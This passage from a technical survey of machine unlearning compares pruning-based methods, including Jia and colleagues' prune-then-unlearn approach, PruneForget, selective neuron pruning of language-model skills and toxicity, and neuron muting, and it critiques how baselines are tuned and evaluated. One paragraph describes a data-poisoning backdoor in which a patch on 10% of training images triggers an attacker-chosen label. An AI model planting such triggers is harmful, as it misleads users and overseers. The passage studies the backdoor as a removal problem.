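Jia and colleagues instead prune the network before unlearning begins. They delete weights without trying to pick out those the network uses for the forget set, then apply a simple unlearning method to the sparse network that remains.

Their theoretical argument concerns gradient ascent on a single training example. It bounds the distance between the weights of the unlearned and retrained models:

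$$e(m) = \mathcal{O}\big(\eta^2\, t\,\lVert m\odot(\theta_t-\theta_0)\rVert_2\,\sigma(m)\big)$$

The mask *m* is 1 for every weight that survives pruning and 0 for every pruned weight. The learning rate is *η*, the number of training steps is *t*, *θ_t − θ_0* is how far training moved the weights, and *σ(m)* is the largest curvature of the loss among the remaining weights. Pruned weights are zero in both models, so they add nothing to the distance. If training had moved all the weights equally, pruning 95% of them would cut the distance term to √0.05 ≈ 22% of its former size. The actual cut is probably smaller, because the pruning method keeps the largest weights, and those have probably moved furthest.

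Lowering the upper bound on the error does not guarantee a lower error. Pruning every weight would bring the bound to zero and leave two identical, useless networks. The experiments are therefore better evidence than the bound. Jia and colleagues set the 95% of weights smallest in magnitude to zero, then removed one class at a time from a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10.

| Method | Forget accuracy: dense | 95% sparse | Retained accuracy: dense | 95% sparse |
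|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0 | 0 | 100.00 | 99.99 |
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 77.47 | 26.36 | 99.87 | 99.87 |
| Gradient ascent | 6.92 | 1.91 | 92.60 | 87.74 |
| Fisher forgetting | 20.07 | 5.17 | 99.45 | 99.48 |
| Influence unlearning | 12.18 | 0.53 | 97.98 | 97.24 |

Influence unlearning uses the curvature of the loss to estimate how the weights would differ without the forget set, then applies that change. All four approximate methods forgot more in the sparse network. Fine-tuning improved most, though the fine-tuned network still recognised a quarter of the removed class, and gradient ascent lost another five points of retained accuracy. Sparsity also lowered the retrained model's accuracy on new pictures from 94.83% to 91.80%, a drop that the retained scores don't show.

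Sparsity had less room to help when Jia and colleagues removed a random 10% of the data. Fine-tuning the dense network already came within 1.4 points of the retrained model's forget accuracy, and sparsity reduced the gap to 0.8 points.

The pruning method matters because the pattern of surviving weights can carry information about the forget set. Iterative magnitude pruning, which alternates between training and pruning, usually finds the most accurate sparse networks, but it trains repeatedly on the full dataset, including the forget set. In these experiments it did not help unlearning, and the unlearning scores worsened as sparsity increased. Removing the smallest weights once, or pruning before training without using the data, worked better.

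Pruning by itself did not remove a backdoor in a test by Jia and colleagues. They altered 10% of the training images so that a small patch in an image would make the network give a label of the attacker's choice. With pruning alone, the patch still worked every time at every sparsity they tried. Fine-tuning the pruned network weakened the backdoor, most of all once sparsity reached 90%.

They also combined the two steps by fine-tuning on the retain set with a penalty on the size of the weights:

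$$\min_\theta\; L(\theta; D_r) + \gamma\,\lVert\theta\rVert_1$$

The penalty pulls every non-zero weight towards zero with the same force, *γ*. The retained loss counteracts this pull on weights that help fit the retained data, but not on those that only the forget set used. The effect is similar to dampening and doesn't require scoring any weights, but it does require retained data and several epochs of training. Jia and colleagues report a 77% gain over ordinary fine-tuning in removing a class, which would lower forget accuracy from 77% to about zero.

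On random data, the best version started with a strong penalty and gradually reduced it. Its forget accuracy was 94.65%, almost identical to the retrained model's 94.59%, and it took 2.5 minutes instead of 42. Accuracy on new pictures was 91.26%, three points below the retrained model's.

### Unlearning and compressing together

Setting scattered weights to zero does not make a network smaller or faster on ordinary hardware, because the hardware still stores the zeros and multiplies by them. *PruneForget* (Tai, Zheng and Yeh, 2026) instead deletes whole channels, each of which is a group of weights that detects one feature. Removing half the channels in every layer of ResNet18 reduces it from 11.17 million weights to 2.80 million and cuts the computation needed to run it by about three quarters.

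Their score for a group of weights *g* resembles the ratio in dampening:

$$S_g = \sqrt{\frac{\lVert\nabla_g L_{\text{uni}}(D_f)\rVert^2}{\lVert\nabla_g L(D_r)\rVert^2+\epsilon}}$$

*L*_uni measures how far the network's predictions are from an even split over the classes, and *ε* is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A high score marks a group that could make the network less certain about the forget set without much effect on the retained data. The method has three stages:

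1. Train for 100 epochs to raise the loss on the forget set and lower it on the retain set, with a penalty that shrinks high-scoring groups more.
2. Divide each group's ordinary pruning score by *S_g* and delete the groups with the lowest results.
3. Train the smaller network for another 100 epochs with the same two losses.

The loss on the forget set stops rising once it reaches the loss of a uniform guess across the classes, about 2.3 for ten classes. Without this limit, gradient ascent has no stopping point.

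Tai and colleagues compare the result with a reference network, retrained without the forget set and then pruned. The table gives their results for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10. Divergence is the KL divergence between a network's outputs and the reference network's. SFRon is an existing unlearning method.

| Procedure | 10% random: forget accuracy | test accuracy | divergence | One class: forget accuracy | test accuracy | divergence |
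|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain, then prune (reference) | 93.97 | 93.74 | 0 | 0 | 94.27 | 0 |
| Prune only | 94.85 | 94.15 | 0.20 | 0 | 94.72 | 0.25 |
| Prune, then SFRon | 79.12 | 90.37 | 0.24 | 0 | 91.94 | 0.46 |
| SFRon, then prune | 94.13 | 93.70 | 0.22 | 0 | 93.60 | 0.33 |
| PruneForget | 93.99 | 93.73 | 0.22 | 0 | 93.86 | 0.28 |

PruneForget matches the reference's accuracy on random data almost exactly, in less than half the time. But pruning with no unlearning step also removed the class completely. Since its forget accuracy was zero, the training before and after pruning almost certainly used only retained data, and that training was evidently enough to remove the class. Pruning alone also produced output probabilities slightly closer to the reference's than PruneForget did, on both forget sets. The evidence for using the forget set to guide pruning is therefore limited to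 small differences in accuracy.

Those differences are clearer when the forget set is a random half of the data. The gap to the reference, averaged over forget, retained and test accuracy, was 0.78 points for pruning alone and 0.06 for PruneForget. Replacing *S_g* with a constant raised the gap to 0.73, so the score contributes. Using only the score's numerator gave a gap of 0.07, so comparing with the retained data added almost nothing.

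The match is also partly due to tuning. Tai and colleagues searched for the best number of retained-data steps per forget step by measuring the gap to the reference itself. They chose 20 when removing 10% of the data and 80 when removing half. Using 20 when removing half gave a gap of 0.70, almost as large as with no unlearning.

In the same experiments, pruning before SFRon worked much worse than pruning after it, although Jia and colleagues recommend pruning first. The two results do not necessarily conflict, because Tai and colleagues remove whole channels and their pruning procedure includes long training on retained data. That training can repair damage from unlearning only if pruning follows unlearning.

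The time saved is largest for image generators, which take much longer to train. For a generator trained on CIFAR-10, retraining and pruning took about 4.6 days, while PruneForget took just over seven hours. When the PruneForget generator was asked for pictures of the removed class, a separate classifier failed to recognise the class in 98.26% of them, compared with 98.39% for the retrained and pruned generator. Pruning alone reached 97.94% in about six hours.

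## How does pruning neurons remove a skill from a language model?

Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, remove a broad skill, such as programming, from a language model by deleting individual neurons, a method they call selective pruning. They find neurons that are much more active on text that shows the unwanted skill than on other text, set those neurons' weights to zero, and do no further training.

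The models are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward block, which processes each position separately:

$$f(z) = W_{\text{out}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{in}}z + b_{\text{in}}) + b_{\text{out}}$$

Here *z* is the list of numbers that represents the text at one position, the *W*s are weight matrices, the *b*s are constants called biases, and *σ* is an activation function that turns most negative values into zero or near zero. Each output of *σ* is the activation of one feed-forward neuron. The neuron's row in *W*_in determines which patterns activate it, and its column in *W*_out determines what it adds to the layer's output.

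An attention block contains several heads. Each head computes a list of values for every token in the context, then averages the lists, giving more weight to the tokens that matter most at the current position. Each entry in the averaged list counts as one attention neuron.

Pochinkov and Schoots delete a feed-forward neuron by setting its row of input weights, its bias and its column of output weights to zero. For an attention neuron, they zero the corresponding row and bias in the head's value projection and the corresponding column in its output projection. The neuron then outputs zero for every input. Most neurons are close to zero on most text, so a deleted neuron behaves like one whose pattern never occurs.

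### Scoring the neurons

The score of a neuron *n* is the ratio of its average activity on the two datasets:

$$\text{score}(n) = \frac{\frac{1}{|D_f|}\sum_{d\in D_f}|z_n(d)|}{\frac{1}{|D_r|}\sum_{d\in D_r}|z_n(d)| + \epsilon}$$

*D_f* and *D_r* are again the forget and retain sets, *z_n(d)* is the neuron's activation on token *d*, and *ε* is a small constant. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on samples of both datasets and record every neuron's activations. Pochinkov and Schoots used samples of 100,000 tokens.
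2. Compute each neuron's score.
3. Delete the 2% of neurons with the highest scores.
4. Run the pruned model on the samples again, recompute the scores and delete the next 2%.

Suppose one neuron has an activation of 2 on one code token in 20 and on one general token in 200, and zero on all other tokens. Its average activation is 0.10 on code and 0.01 on general text, so its score is about 10. A second neuron is active on almost every token, with averages of 2.0 on code and 1.6 on general text, so its score is 1.25. The method deletes the first neuron, even though the second is 20 times as active on code. Removing the second would probably hurt the model's coding more, but it would also damage the model's other abilities.

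The ratio can overrate neurons that are barely active. A neuron with averages of 0.0002 and 0.00001 would score 20 if *ε* were negligible, although deleting it would change almost nothing. A larger *ε* moves such neurons down the ranking. The score also ignores the neuron's outgoing weights, so it measures how active a neuron is, not how much it affects the output. But computing the score requires no gradients, and all the experiments ran on a single consumer graphics card.

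Recomputing the scores matters because other parts of a network can take over the work of a deleted part. A backup neuron may become active only after the main one is deleted, so scores from the original model would miss it. In a test on OPT-1.3B, a Meta model with 1.3 billion weights, scoring once worked about as well as repeated scoring while few neurons had been removed. Later in pruning, removing more neurons based on the fixed scores sometimes made the model better at code. Repeated scoring therefore seems worth the extra time mainly for heavy pruning.

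### Removing programming ability

In the main experiment, the forget set was code from GitHub, and the retain set was the Pile, a large collection of general text, without its GitHub portion. The models date from 2019 to 2023 and are far weaker than current ones, so the results are now mostly of historical interest. To trace the whole trade-off, Pochinkov and Schoots pruned each model until no neurons were left, measuring how often it predicted the next token correctly.

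Pruning reduced OPT-6.7B's code accuracy by about 35% of its starting value by the time accuracy on general text had fallen by 5%, and by about 80% by the time general accuracy had fallen by 20%. The smaller OPT-1.3B initially predicted 70% of code tokens and 51% of general tokens correctly. From a similar start, the heavier pruning would leave about 14% on code and 41% on general text, and that drop in general accuracy is serious for a model that is supposed to keep working. Pruning looks more selective when measured by perplexity, which rises as a model assigns lower probability to the correct next token. Perplexity on code rose 64-fold by the time it had doubled on general text.

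The table gives the largest gap, in percentage points, between the loss on code and the loss on general text at any of the 50 pruning steps.

| Model | Feed-forward neurons | Attention neurons | Dropout in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 59.6 | 28.4 | 10% |
| Galactica-1.3B | 52.4 | 41.7 | 10% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 46.2 | 46.6 | None |
| RoBERTa-355M | 58.3 | 41.5 | 10% |

Feed-forward neurons were a better target than attention neurons in three of the four models. Pochinkov and Schoots write that they were also marginally better in Pythia, but attention neurons are slightly ahead in their figures. Each figure is the best point on a curve, picked afterwards, and the gap alone does not show how much general accuracy the model had lost at that point. Deleting whole attention heads was much less selective. After 20 steps, it produced gaps of 15 to 19 points on a different accuracy measure,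 compared with 39 to 66 for feed-forward neurons.

Much of code consists of line breaks, brackets and spaces, so a fall in accuracy could reflect only trouble with punctuation. Pochinkov and Schoots checked this by leaving out the 50 most common tokens, and the pruning then looked slightly more selective. They acknowledge that the pruned model may have lost its knowledge of programming or only its ability to handle text laid out like code, and that measuring next-token accuracy does not show which.

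### Does dropout make neurons specialise?

Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random share of activations at each step, so that the network cannot rely too heavily on any one of them. Pythia, the only one of the four models trained without dropout, had the smallest gap for feed-forward neurons. Pochinkov and Schoots had expected the opposite, because they thought dropout would spread each skill over more neurons and make skills harder to separate. They suggest that dropout instead makes neurons more specific to one task, and that applying it to attention neurons during training might make those easier to prune selectively too.

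Comparing these four models cannot establish this, because they also differ in other ways. OPT uses a different activation function from the other three, Galactica has no biases, and RoBERTa fills in missing words instead of continuing a text and is about a quarter of the size of the others. The models also learned from different data. OPT and Galactica had the same dropout rate, yet their feed-forward gaps differ by 7.2 points, more than the 6.2-point difference between Galactica and Pythia. A proper test would be to train one model twice, with and without dropout, and keep everything else the same.

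### Toxic comments

Pochinkov and Schoots also used the method to reduce toxicity. Their forget set was comments that people had labelled toxic, and their retain set was civil comments. They pruned 0.5% of the feed-forward neurons and 0.5% of the attention neurons in Llama 2 7B, then had it complete a prompt 1,000 times. The share of toxic completions fell from 1.5% to zero, and accuracy on MMLU, the test of general knowledge, fell from 33.6% to 33.0%.

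Llama 2 produced so few toxic completions before pruning that the whole improvement amounts to about 15 completions. Pochinkov and Schoots had already switched prompts because the one they had used on an older model drew toxic answers from Llama 2 less than 1% of the time. Llama 2's MMLU accuracy also started low, only about nine points above guessing. GPT-2 Large provides a somewhat better test. When they removed 6.5% of its attention neurons, its toxic completions fell from 3.5% to 0.3%, while its perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 18.0 to 18.5.

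After a second pruning step of the same size, Llama 2's MMLU accuracy fell to zero and its perplexity rose above 100,000. Attention pruning alone did not cause this, so Pochinkov and Schoots suspect that the step deleted a few critical feed-forward neurons with very large activations. Anyone using the method would therefore need to test the model after every step, because a harmless step can be followed by a damaging one.

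### Do skills have their own neurons?

Selective pruning works only to the extent that skills are separable. If a neuron serves both Python and other programming languages, its score with Python as the forget set will be near 1, and the method will prune it late. The method then has to either leave part of the Python skill intact or damage other skills as well. Pochinkov and Schoots found that Python was harder to separate from other code than code was from general text. In vision transformers, by contrast, they could separate recognizing birds from recognizing other objects fairly well.

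There is good evidence that neurons specialise to some degree. In *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2023) evaluated individual neurons and concluded that each mainly specialises in one function. In *Exploring the Limits of Pruning*, Siam, Tausif-Ul-Islam and colleagues (2026) studied models specialised in mathematics or programming. They ranked feed-forward neurons by how many standard deviations more active they were on the model's speciality than on reading questions and everyday conversation. Deleting the top 10% reduced accuracy on the speciality to almost nothing, while answers on the other tasks stayed fairly close to the original model's. Deleting the bottom 10% lowered the 7-billion-weight mathematics model's accuracy only from 94% to 92%.

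This shows that mathematics and small talk, which are fairly easy to tell apart, depend on partly different neurons. Siam and colleagues left code out of the comparison for the mathematics models because earlier research suggests that code and mathematics share underlying structure. Removing a dangerous skill is usually harder, because useful skills are closely related to it.

Proud and Fram (2026), in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, tested a case like that. They tried to remove Qwen3-8B's ability to write Perl while keeping its ability in Python and Bash, which are also often used for scripts. They retrained the feed-forward weights in every layer, rather than pruning neurons, so that the activations on Perl moved towards a random direction. In three of five runs, the share of Bash problems solved dropped by more than ten points before Perl reached the target. The same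 happened in all five runs with Bash added to the retain set.

Proud and Fram also tried four methods that first locate the weights or features behind a fact and then edit only those. None clearly beat untargeted editing. One method lowered accuracy on facts about film directors from 90% to only 66–70% before it damaged neighbouring facts. With another, the edited models resisted attempts to restore the knowledge, but so did several models in which randomly chosen features had been edited. They conclude that training scatters related concepts across shared weights. They propose confining what a model learns about a risky domain to a removable set of weights during training, instead of searching for it afterwards. They did not test selective pruning, so this is indirect evidence against it, but pruning also assumes that the knowledge to be removed sits in weights that can be found and edited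 separately.

A successful edit to selected neurons does not show that the knowledge was stored there. *LACUNA* (2026) cites earlier work by Hase and colleagues, who found that successful unlearning does not depend on editing the parameters that localisation methods pick. Comparing two localisation methods shows only whether they agree, not where the knowledge is stored. The LACUNA testbed avoids this problem by fixing where a model will store certain knowledge before the model learns it.

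The score also depends on a forget set that captures the skill. Programming is convenient because GitHub holds plenty of code and little other text. Pochinkov and Schoots hope that the method will extend to skills such as manipulation, but nobody has a comparable collection of manipulative text. If all the examples were sales emails, the highest scores might go to neurons that respond to the emails' style rather than to manipulation.

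### Turning neurons down

Deletion is a crude way to treat a neuron that serves several purposes. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Memories, Muting Neurons*, reduce a neuron's output instead. They multiply each feed-forward neuron's activation by a mask value between 0 and 1 and train only the mask, leaving the model's weights frozen:

$$\min_M\; -L_f + \lambda L_n + \eta R(M)$$

*L_f* is the loss on the passages to be forgotten, so the first term raises it. *R(M)* penalises masking too many neurons, and *λ* and *η* set the balance between the terms. The middle term protects general abilities such as grammar without using the original training data. Hou and colleagues have a second language model replace some of the words in each passage, then penalise any change in the model's predictions on the altered text. A neuron that handles grammar matters to both versions, so the mask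 should not weaken it. After training, they keep the reduced values for about 1% of the neurons and restore the rest to full strength.

The tests aimed to make GPT-Neo models with up to 2.7 billion weights forget passages they had memorised. Accuracy on other language tasks fell by 0.1% in the largest model, and by about 1% in the 1.3-billion-weight model when there were 256 passages to forget. A rival method that zeroes selected neurons did much more damage, but it also selects them differently, so the comparison does not show how much muting neurons, rather than zeroing them, helps.

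The mask also picked many neurons that had little effect on memorisation. In the 1.3-billion-weight model, it selected more neurons in the early layers than in the later ones, but muting the selected neurons in the first ten layers reduced memorisation by only 2%, compared with 55% for those in later layers. A high ranking in this kind of search is therefore weak evidence that a neuron holds the memory.

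Other methods handle shared neurons by retraining them. *CLUE* (2025) sorts neurons by whether they are needed for the forget set, the retain set or both, and trains each group towards a different objective. *SIMU* (2025) updates only the neurons that contribute most to the forget set, instead of deleting them. *Cross-Modal Unlearning via Influential Neuron Path Editing in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) zeroes the neurons it finds and then fine-tunes the model, because pruning alone risks losing general knowledge where neurons overlap.

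### Models that take both pictures and text

A model that takes pictures and text as input can produce the same fact in response to either. Liu, Dou and colleagues (2025) found in *Modality-Aware Neuron Pruning for Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* that unlearning with pictures of a person often left the model able to answer written questions about that person. To satisfy a privacy request, unlearning would have to work for both kinds of input.

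MANU reuses the ratio of importance on the forget set to importance on the retain set, but defines importance differently. It adds up four measures, three of which compare a neuron's activity on pictures with text to its activity on text alone. The simplest divides the difference between the two average activities by their sum, so a neuron with averages of 0.9 and 0.1 gets 0.8, and one with 0.5 and 0.5 gets zero. These three measures find neurons that favour one kind of input, but would give zero to a neuron that represents the person equally in both. Only the fourth, which measures how much the activity varies, could pick out that neuron.

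Liu and colleagues tested MANU on LLaVA-1.5-7B, which they had first trained on a set of invented profiles. The table shows accuracy on multiple-choice questions, averaged over both kinds of input, when the task was to remove 10% of the profiles.

| Neurons pruned | Profiles to forget | Retained profiles | Real celebrities |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.15 | 46.68 | 51.80 |
| 2% | 38.36 | 44.89 | 48.02 |
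| 5% | 37.79 | 41.60 | 45.04 |
| 10% | 34.81 | 34.22 | 43.10 |

Pruning 2% of the neurons lowered the model's score by 11 points on the profiles it was meant to forget and by 2 on the retained profiles. Pruning a further 8% lowered the score by only 4 more points on the profiles to be forgotten but by 11 more on the retained ones, so the additional neurons mostly supported other knowledge. Liu and colleagues describe the work as preliminary because the balance between forgetting and retention depends heavily on the share of neurons pruned.

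### When deletion can push either way

Damaging the neurons used for programming generally makes the model worse at it, which is the aim. Social bias is different, because a model can err towards a stereotype or against it. In *Fairness Pruning*, Martra, Martínez Cámara and Ureña López (2026) looked for the neurons behind social bias using pairs of prompts that differ in one word, such as a Christian or a Muslim applying for a job. A neuron's score is the absolute difference between its average activations on the two prompts, averaged over all pairs. They set between 1 and 40 of the highest-scoring feed-forward neurons to zero and measured bias with BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about people from different groups. The text contains the answer to the clear questions but not to the ambiguous ones. A positive bias score means the model's errors lean towards the stereotype, and a negative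 one means they lean against it.

| Model | Neurons zeroed for religion | Religious bias, ambiguous questions | Religious bias, clear questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0 | 5.33 | 3.74 |
| | 1 | 5.00 | 4.76 |
| | 5 | 3.67 | 4.63 |
| | 40 | 6.67 | 6.62 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0 | 6.00 | 3.84 |
| | 5 | 6.67 | 4.00 |
| | 20 | 1.50 | −1.67 |

The same intervention could lower or raise bias, depending on how many neurons it removed and on the type of question. Martra and colleagues trace this to the absolute value in the score, which discards the direction of the effect. A neuron that pushes the model towards a stereotype can score as high as one that pushes it away, so the scores can't predict the result of deleting both. Zeroing one set of five neurons changed a story in which a police officer threatens to shoot a Black man into one in which the officer searches him. It also made the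 neighbours in a story about a Latino family openly hostile.

Pruning hardly changed general abilities. Four pruned versions of the 1B model kept an average of 99.49% of the original performance across five standard tests, which is unsurprising because at most 20 of 131,072 neurons were removed. Martra and colleagues take the shifts in bias as proof that the chosen neurons matter, but they did not prune randomly chosen neurons for comparison. The scores on ambiguous questions are consistent with a set of 600, in which case the fall from 5.33 to 3.67 is a net change of ten answers. The shift in the 3B model is larger and harder to dismiss.

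The neurons for different kinds of bias also overlap more than the paper suggests. Martra and colleagues report a Jaccard index of 0.20 to 0.32 between pairs of categories in the Llama models. This index is the number of shared neurons divided by the number of different neurons in the two lists combined. They infer that at least two thirds of each category's neurons are unique to it. But two lists of 100 neurons with 46 in common contain 154 different neurons, which gives an index of 0.30. By that arithmetic, any two categories share between a third and a half of their neurons.

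Martra and colleagues plan to use prompt pairs in which one version is known to produce the biased response, so that the score can keep its sign. Selective pruning has a similar limitation, since mean absolute activation cannot distinguish a neuron that produces toxic text from one that responds to toxic text and restrains it. *Fairness Evaluation and Inference Level Mitigation in LLMs* (2025) suppresses neurons only while a running measure of bias in the conversation is above a threshold. This avoids permanent damage, but because the weights are unchanged, anyone with a copy can run the model without the suppression.

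## How much retained performance does each method cost?

Two studies removed the rocket class from networks that sort CIFAR-100 images into 100 classes. Foster and colleagues tested dampening on ResNet18 and a vision transformer, while Pochinkov and Schoots tested neuron pruning on a vision transformer. Both studies also ran the older methods as baselines.

| Model | ResNet18: retained | forget | Vision transformer, dampening study: retained | forget | Vision transformer, pruning study: retained | forget |
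|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.27 | 80.90 | 88.88 | 94.70 | 89.8 | 93.9 |
| Retrained | 72.83 | 0 | 90.07 | 0 | 90.1 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 64.05 | 0 | 80.82 | 0.46 | 85.5 | 60.1 |
| Incompetent teacher | 74.53 | 0 | 87.46 | 4.20 | 87.6 | 0 |
| UNSIR | 73.89 | 28.66 | 88.47 | 65.32 | 84.0 | 0 |
| Random relabelling ("amnesiac") | 73.34 | 0 | 87.92 | 0 | 86.4 | 0 |
| Dampening | 74.54 | 0 | 88.90 | 0 | 88.9 | 0 |
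| Neuron pruning | – | – | – | – | 89.4 | 0 |

Pochinkov and Schoots did not retrain a network, so the last two figures in the "Retrained" row are Foster and colleagues' own, rounded.

Retained accuracy here almost certainly means accuracy on new pictures of the other 99 classes, because networks of this kind fit their training pictures almost perfectly. In *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, a network retrained on CIFAR-100 scored 99.9% on its training pictures and 72.1% on new ones.

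On ResNet18, the teacher and dampening each lowered retained accuracy by less than two points, and both left the network more accurate than the retrained model. This isn't evidence that they beat retraining, because an unlearned network starts from the original's accuracy, which was 3.4 points above the retrained model's. Removing one class in 100 should not cause a gap that large, so the original and retrained networks probably just trained differently. The drop from the original is a better measure of a method's effect on retained performance.

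### Rockets are an easy case

Foster and colleagues repeated the test with babies, lamps, mushrooms and sea. The ranges below cover all five classes.

| Method | ResNet18: retained | forget | Vision transformer: retained | forget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 63.80–64.05 | 0 | 80.25–81.14 | 0–2.33 |
| Incompetent teacher | 74.53–74.76 | 0–0.08 | 87.42–87.72 | 4.20–51.13 |
| UNSIR | 73.71–74.16 | 11.70–28.66 | 88.44–88.85 | 1.97–83.94 |
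| Random relabelling | 73.14–73.69 | 0 | 87.92–88.43 | 0 |
| Dampening | 44.05–76.08 | 0 | 87.95–89.06 | 0–36.89 |

On the vision transformer, the teacher method did best when the forget set was rockets. When it was sea, the network still classified half of the sea pictures correctly. On ResNet18, dampening averaged 68.8% retained accuracy, well below the teacher method's 74.6%, because of one bad result on babies. A stricter threshold fixes that result and brings the two methods level.

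Random relabelling, the crudest method except for fine-tuning, was the most dependable on these two measures. It reduced accuracy on every forgotten class to zero in both networks, and lowered retained accuracy by about three points on ResNet18 and less than one on the vision transformer. It does much worse when the forget set is a random sample, where zero accuracy is the wrong target.

### Why two studies disagree about the same baselines

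The two vision transformer tests gave conflicting results for UNSIR. In the dampening study, it lowered retained accuracy by 0.4 points, but the network still recognised 65% of rockets. In the pruning study, it removed the class completely and lowered retained accuracy by 5.8 points. Fine-tuning showed the reverse pattern. It removed rockets in the dampening study and lowered retained accuracy by eight points, but in the pruning study the network still recognised 60% of them and retained accuracy fell by four points.

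The settings for each baseline are a likelier cause of the gap than a difference between the two starting networks, which would probably have pushed both baselines in the same direction. Both studies fine-tuned for five epochs, so the number of epochs cannot explain the gap, and the learning rate is the most likely explanation. UNSIR was just as sensitive to its impair rate in Tarun and colleagues' tests. Batch size and the amount of retained data also matter because they determine how many updates the network receives.

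A third set of results suggests that the dampening study ran UNSIR too gently. Chundawat and colleagues, who include the inventors of UNSIR, compared it with their teacher method in eight tests on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. UNSIR reached zero forget accuracy in every test. The teacher method kept more retained accuracy in seven of the eight, but its forget accuracy was as high as 14%. On that evidence, UNSIR removes a class thoroughly but loses a few points of retained accuracy, as it also appears to do in the pruning study.

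A weakly tuned baseline makes a new method look better by comparison, so someone who read only the dampening study would conclude that UNSIR does not work. Foster and colleagues tuned dampening with a 50-run search, partly on rockets, but describe no such search for the baselines. If two methods are equally good, the one that gets the best of 50 attempts will usually beat the one that gets a single attempt.

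Triantafillou and colleagues tried to avoid this in the NeurIPS competition. They tuned the established methods on the competition's final score, since weaker tuning could have made the new entries falsely look like progress. They concede that this is often impractical because the score takes so much computation. *How Does Overparameterization Affect Machine Unlearning of Deep Neural Networks?* (2025) instead tunes each method on validation data, separately for every architecture, network width and dataset, and warns that settings carried over from elsewhere can severely degrade a method. *Erase at the Core* (2026) also searches for settings for every baseline, using its own evaluation.

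Running every unlearning method with identical settings makes the comparison unfair. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) reports that most benchmarks for models that take images and text do this, although the methods work in quite different ranges of settings. Without separate tuning, many configurations lowered performance on the forget and retain sets equally. After a search for each method's settings, the strongest methods lowered performance clearly more on the forget set than on the retain set.

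A fairer comparison tunes each method separately. Vahedifar and colleagues tried 36 combinations of settings for the incompetent teacher, 36 for UNSIR and 12 for fine-tuning. The teacher and UNSIR had access to the same random 10% of the retain set. The result still depends on the search objective, because tuning for the lowest forget accuracy will select different settings than tuning for the closest match to retraining.

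### What the average hides

Cheng and colleagues warned that average retained accuracy could miss damage to the images most similar to the forget set, in which case better tuning doesn't help.

In *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, Dolgova and Stich removed half of the couch pictures from a network trained on CIFAR-100. The other 250 couch pictures stayed in the retain set and made up about 0.5% of it. The table gives averages over five runs.

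| Method | Forgotten couches | Remaining couches | All retained pictures | New couches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 47.4 | 99.7 | 99.9 | 49.6 |
| Fine-tuning | 79.0 | 95.2 | 94.1 | 58.6 |
| Random relabelling | 73.2 | 88.2 | 94.6 | 50.2 |
| Gradient ascent | 68.6 | 66.6 | 98.6 | 31.0 |
| Influence unlearning | 70.6 | 74.6 | 99.6 | 32.0 |
| Local teacher | 53.4 | 97.4 | 99.4 | 43.0 |

Influence unlearning, which estimates how the weights would differ without the forget set, looks almost harmless when accuracy is averaged over all retained pictures. It lowered accuracy on the 250 remaining couches by 25 points, but this moves the overall average by only 0.13 points. When the researchers removed 90% of the couches, accuracy on the 50 that remained was 17.6%, compared with 98.8% for the retrained model, while accuracy on the whole retain set was still 97.8%.

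The damage extended beyond couches. The researchers ranked retained and new pictures by how closely the network's internal features for them matched the forget set's average features. For most methods, the gap to the retrained model was largest for the pictures that matched most closely.

A simple case explains why. For linear regression with one deleted example *x_f*, Dolgova and Stich prove that gradient ascent raises the squared error on a retained example *x_q*, compared with retraining, by roughly

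$$c\,\sigma^2\,\langle x_q, x_f\rangle^2$$

where *σ²* is the noise in the data and *c* depends on the training steps but not on *x_q*. The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which is large when two examples have similar features. Each step of gradient ascent adds a multiple of *x_f* to the weights, so the prediction for *x_q* moves in proportion to the overlap. If all features have length one, an example with a similarity of 0.9 suffers nine times the extra error of one with a similarity of 0.3.

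Further training on retained data only partly repairs this. In a second analysis, which covers random relabelling with two classes, training on the full retain set eventually restores agreement with the retrained model on every retained training example, but the model can still get new examples wrong if they share features with the forget set. High accuracy on the retained training examples is therefore weak evidence that a repair has worked.

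The experiments did not include the incompetent teacher, UNSIR, dampening or neuron pruning. But the argument should apply to the incompetent teacher with little change, because random labels for two classes average to a target of one half for each class, the same even split that an ideal incompetent teacher gives.

The damage can also spread beyond classes similar to the forgotten one. Using dampening to remove the "baby" class from ResNet18 lowered accuracy on the retained classes by 32 points. Even if the network had lost the four other classes of people entirely, that would account for only about three of those points.

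### A teacher trained on the neighbours

Dolgova and Stich trace the damage to the targets. Random answers on the forget set conflict with what a retrained model would predict there, and the conflict spreads to similar pictures. Their remedy, Local Teacher Distillation, gets better targets from a small network trained on the forget set's neighbours:

1. Average the original model's features over the forget set, and pick the 1,000 retained pictures whose features are most similar to that average.
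2. Train a small network, ResNet-8, on those pictures and their true labels.
3. Run this teacher on the forget set, keep its three highest probabilities for each picture, and rescale them to add up to one.
4. Train the original model for 20 epochs on the whole retain set with true labels and on the forget set with the teacher's probabilities.

The teacher trains on the remaining couches but not the forgotten ones, so it recognises about as many of the forgotten couches (47.9%) as the retrained model does (47.4%). The unlearned model lost only two points on the remaining couches but nearly seven on new couches, where random relabelling happened to match the retrained model.

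The choice of neighbours was essential. A thousand retained pictures drawn at random would contain about five couches, and a teacher trained on a random set recognised almost none of the forgotten couches. The unlearned model then recognised 20% of them, far fewer than the retrained model. Using the neighbours' labels directly, without training a teacher, left forget accuracy too high, at 67% with 1,000 neighbours and 83% with 500. Forget accuracy was also too high, at 99%, when the teacher reused the original model's features, which still encoded the forgotten couches.

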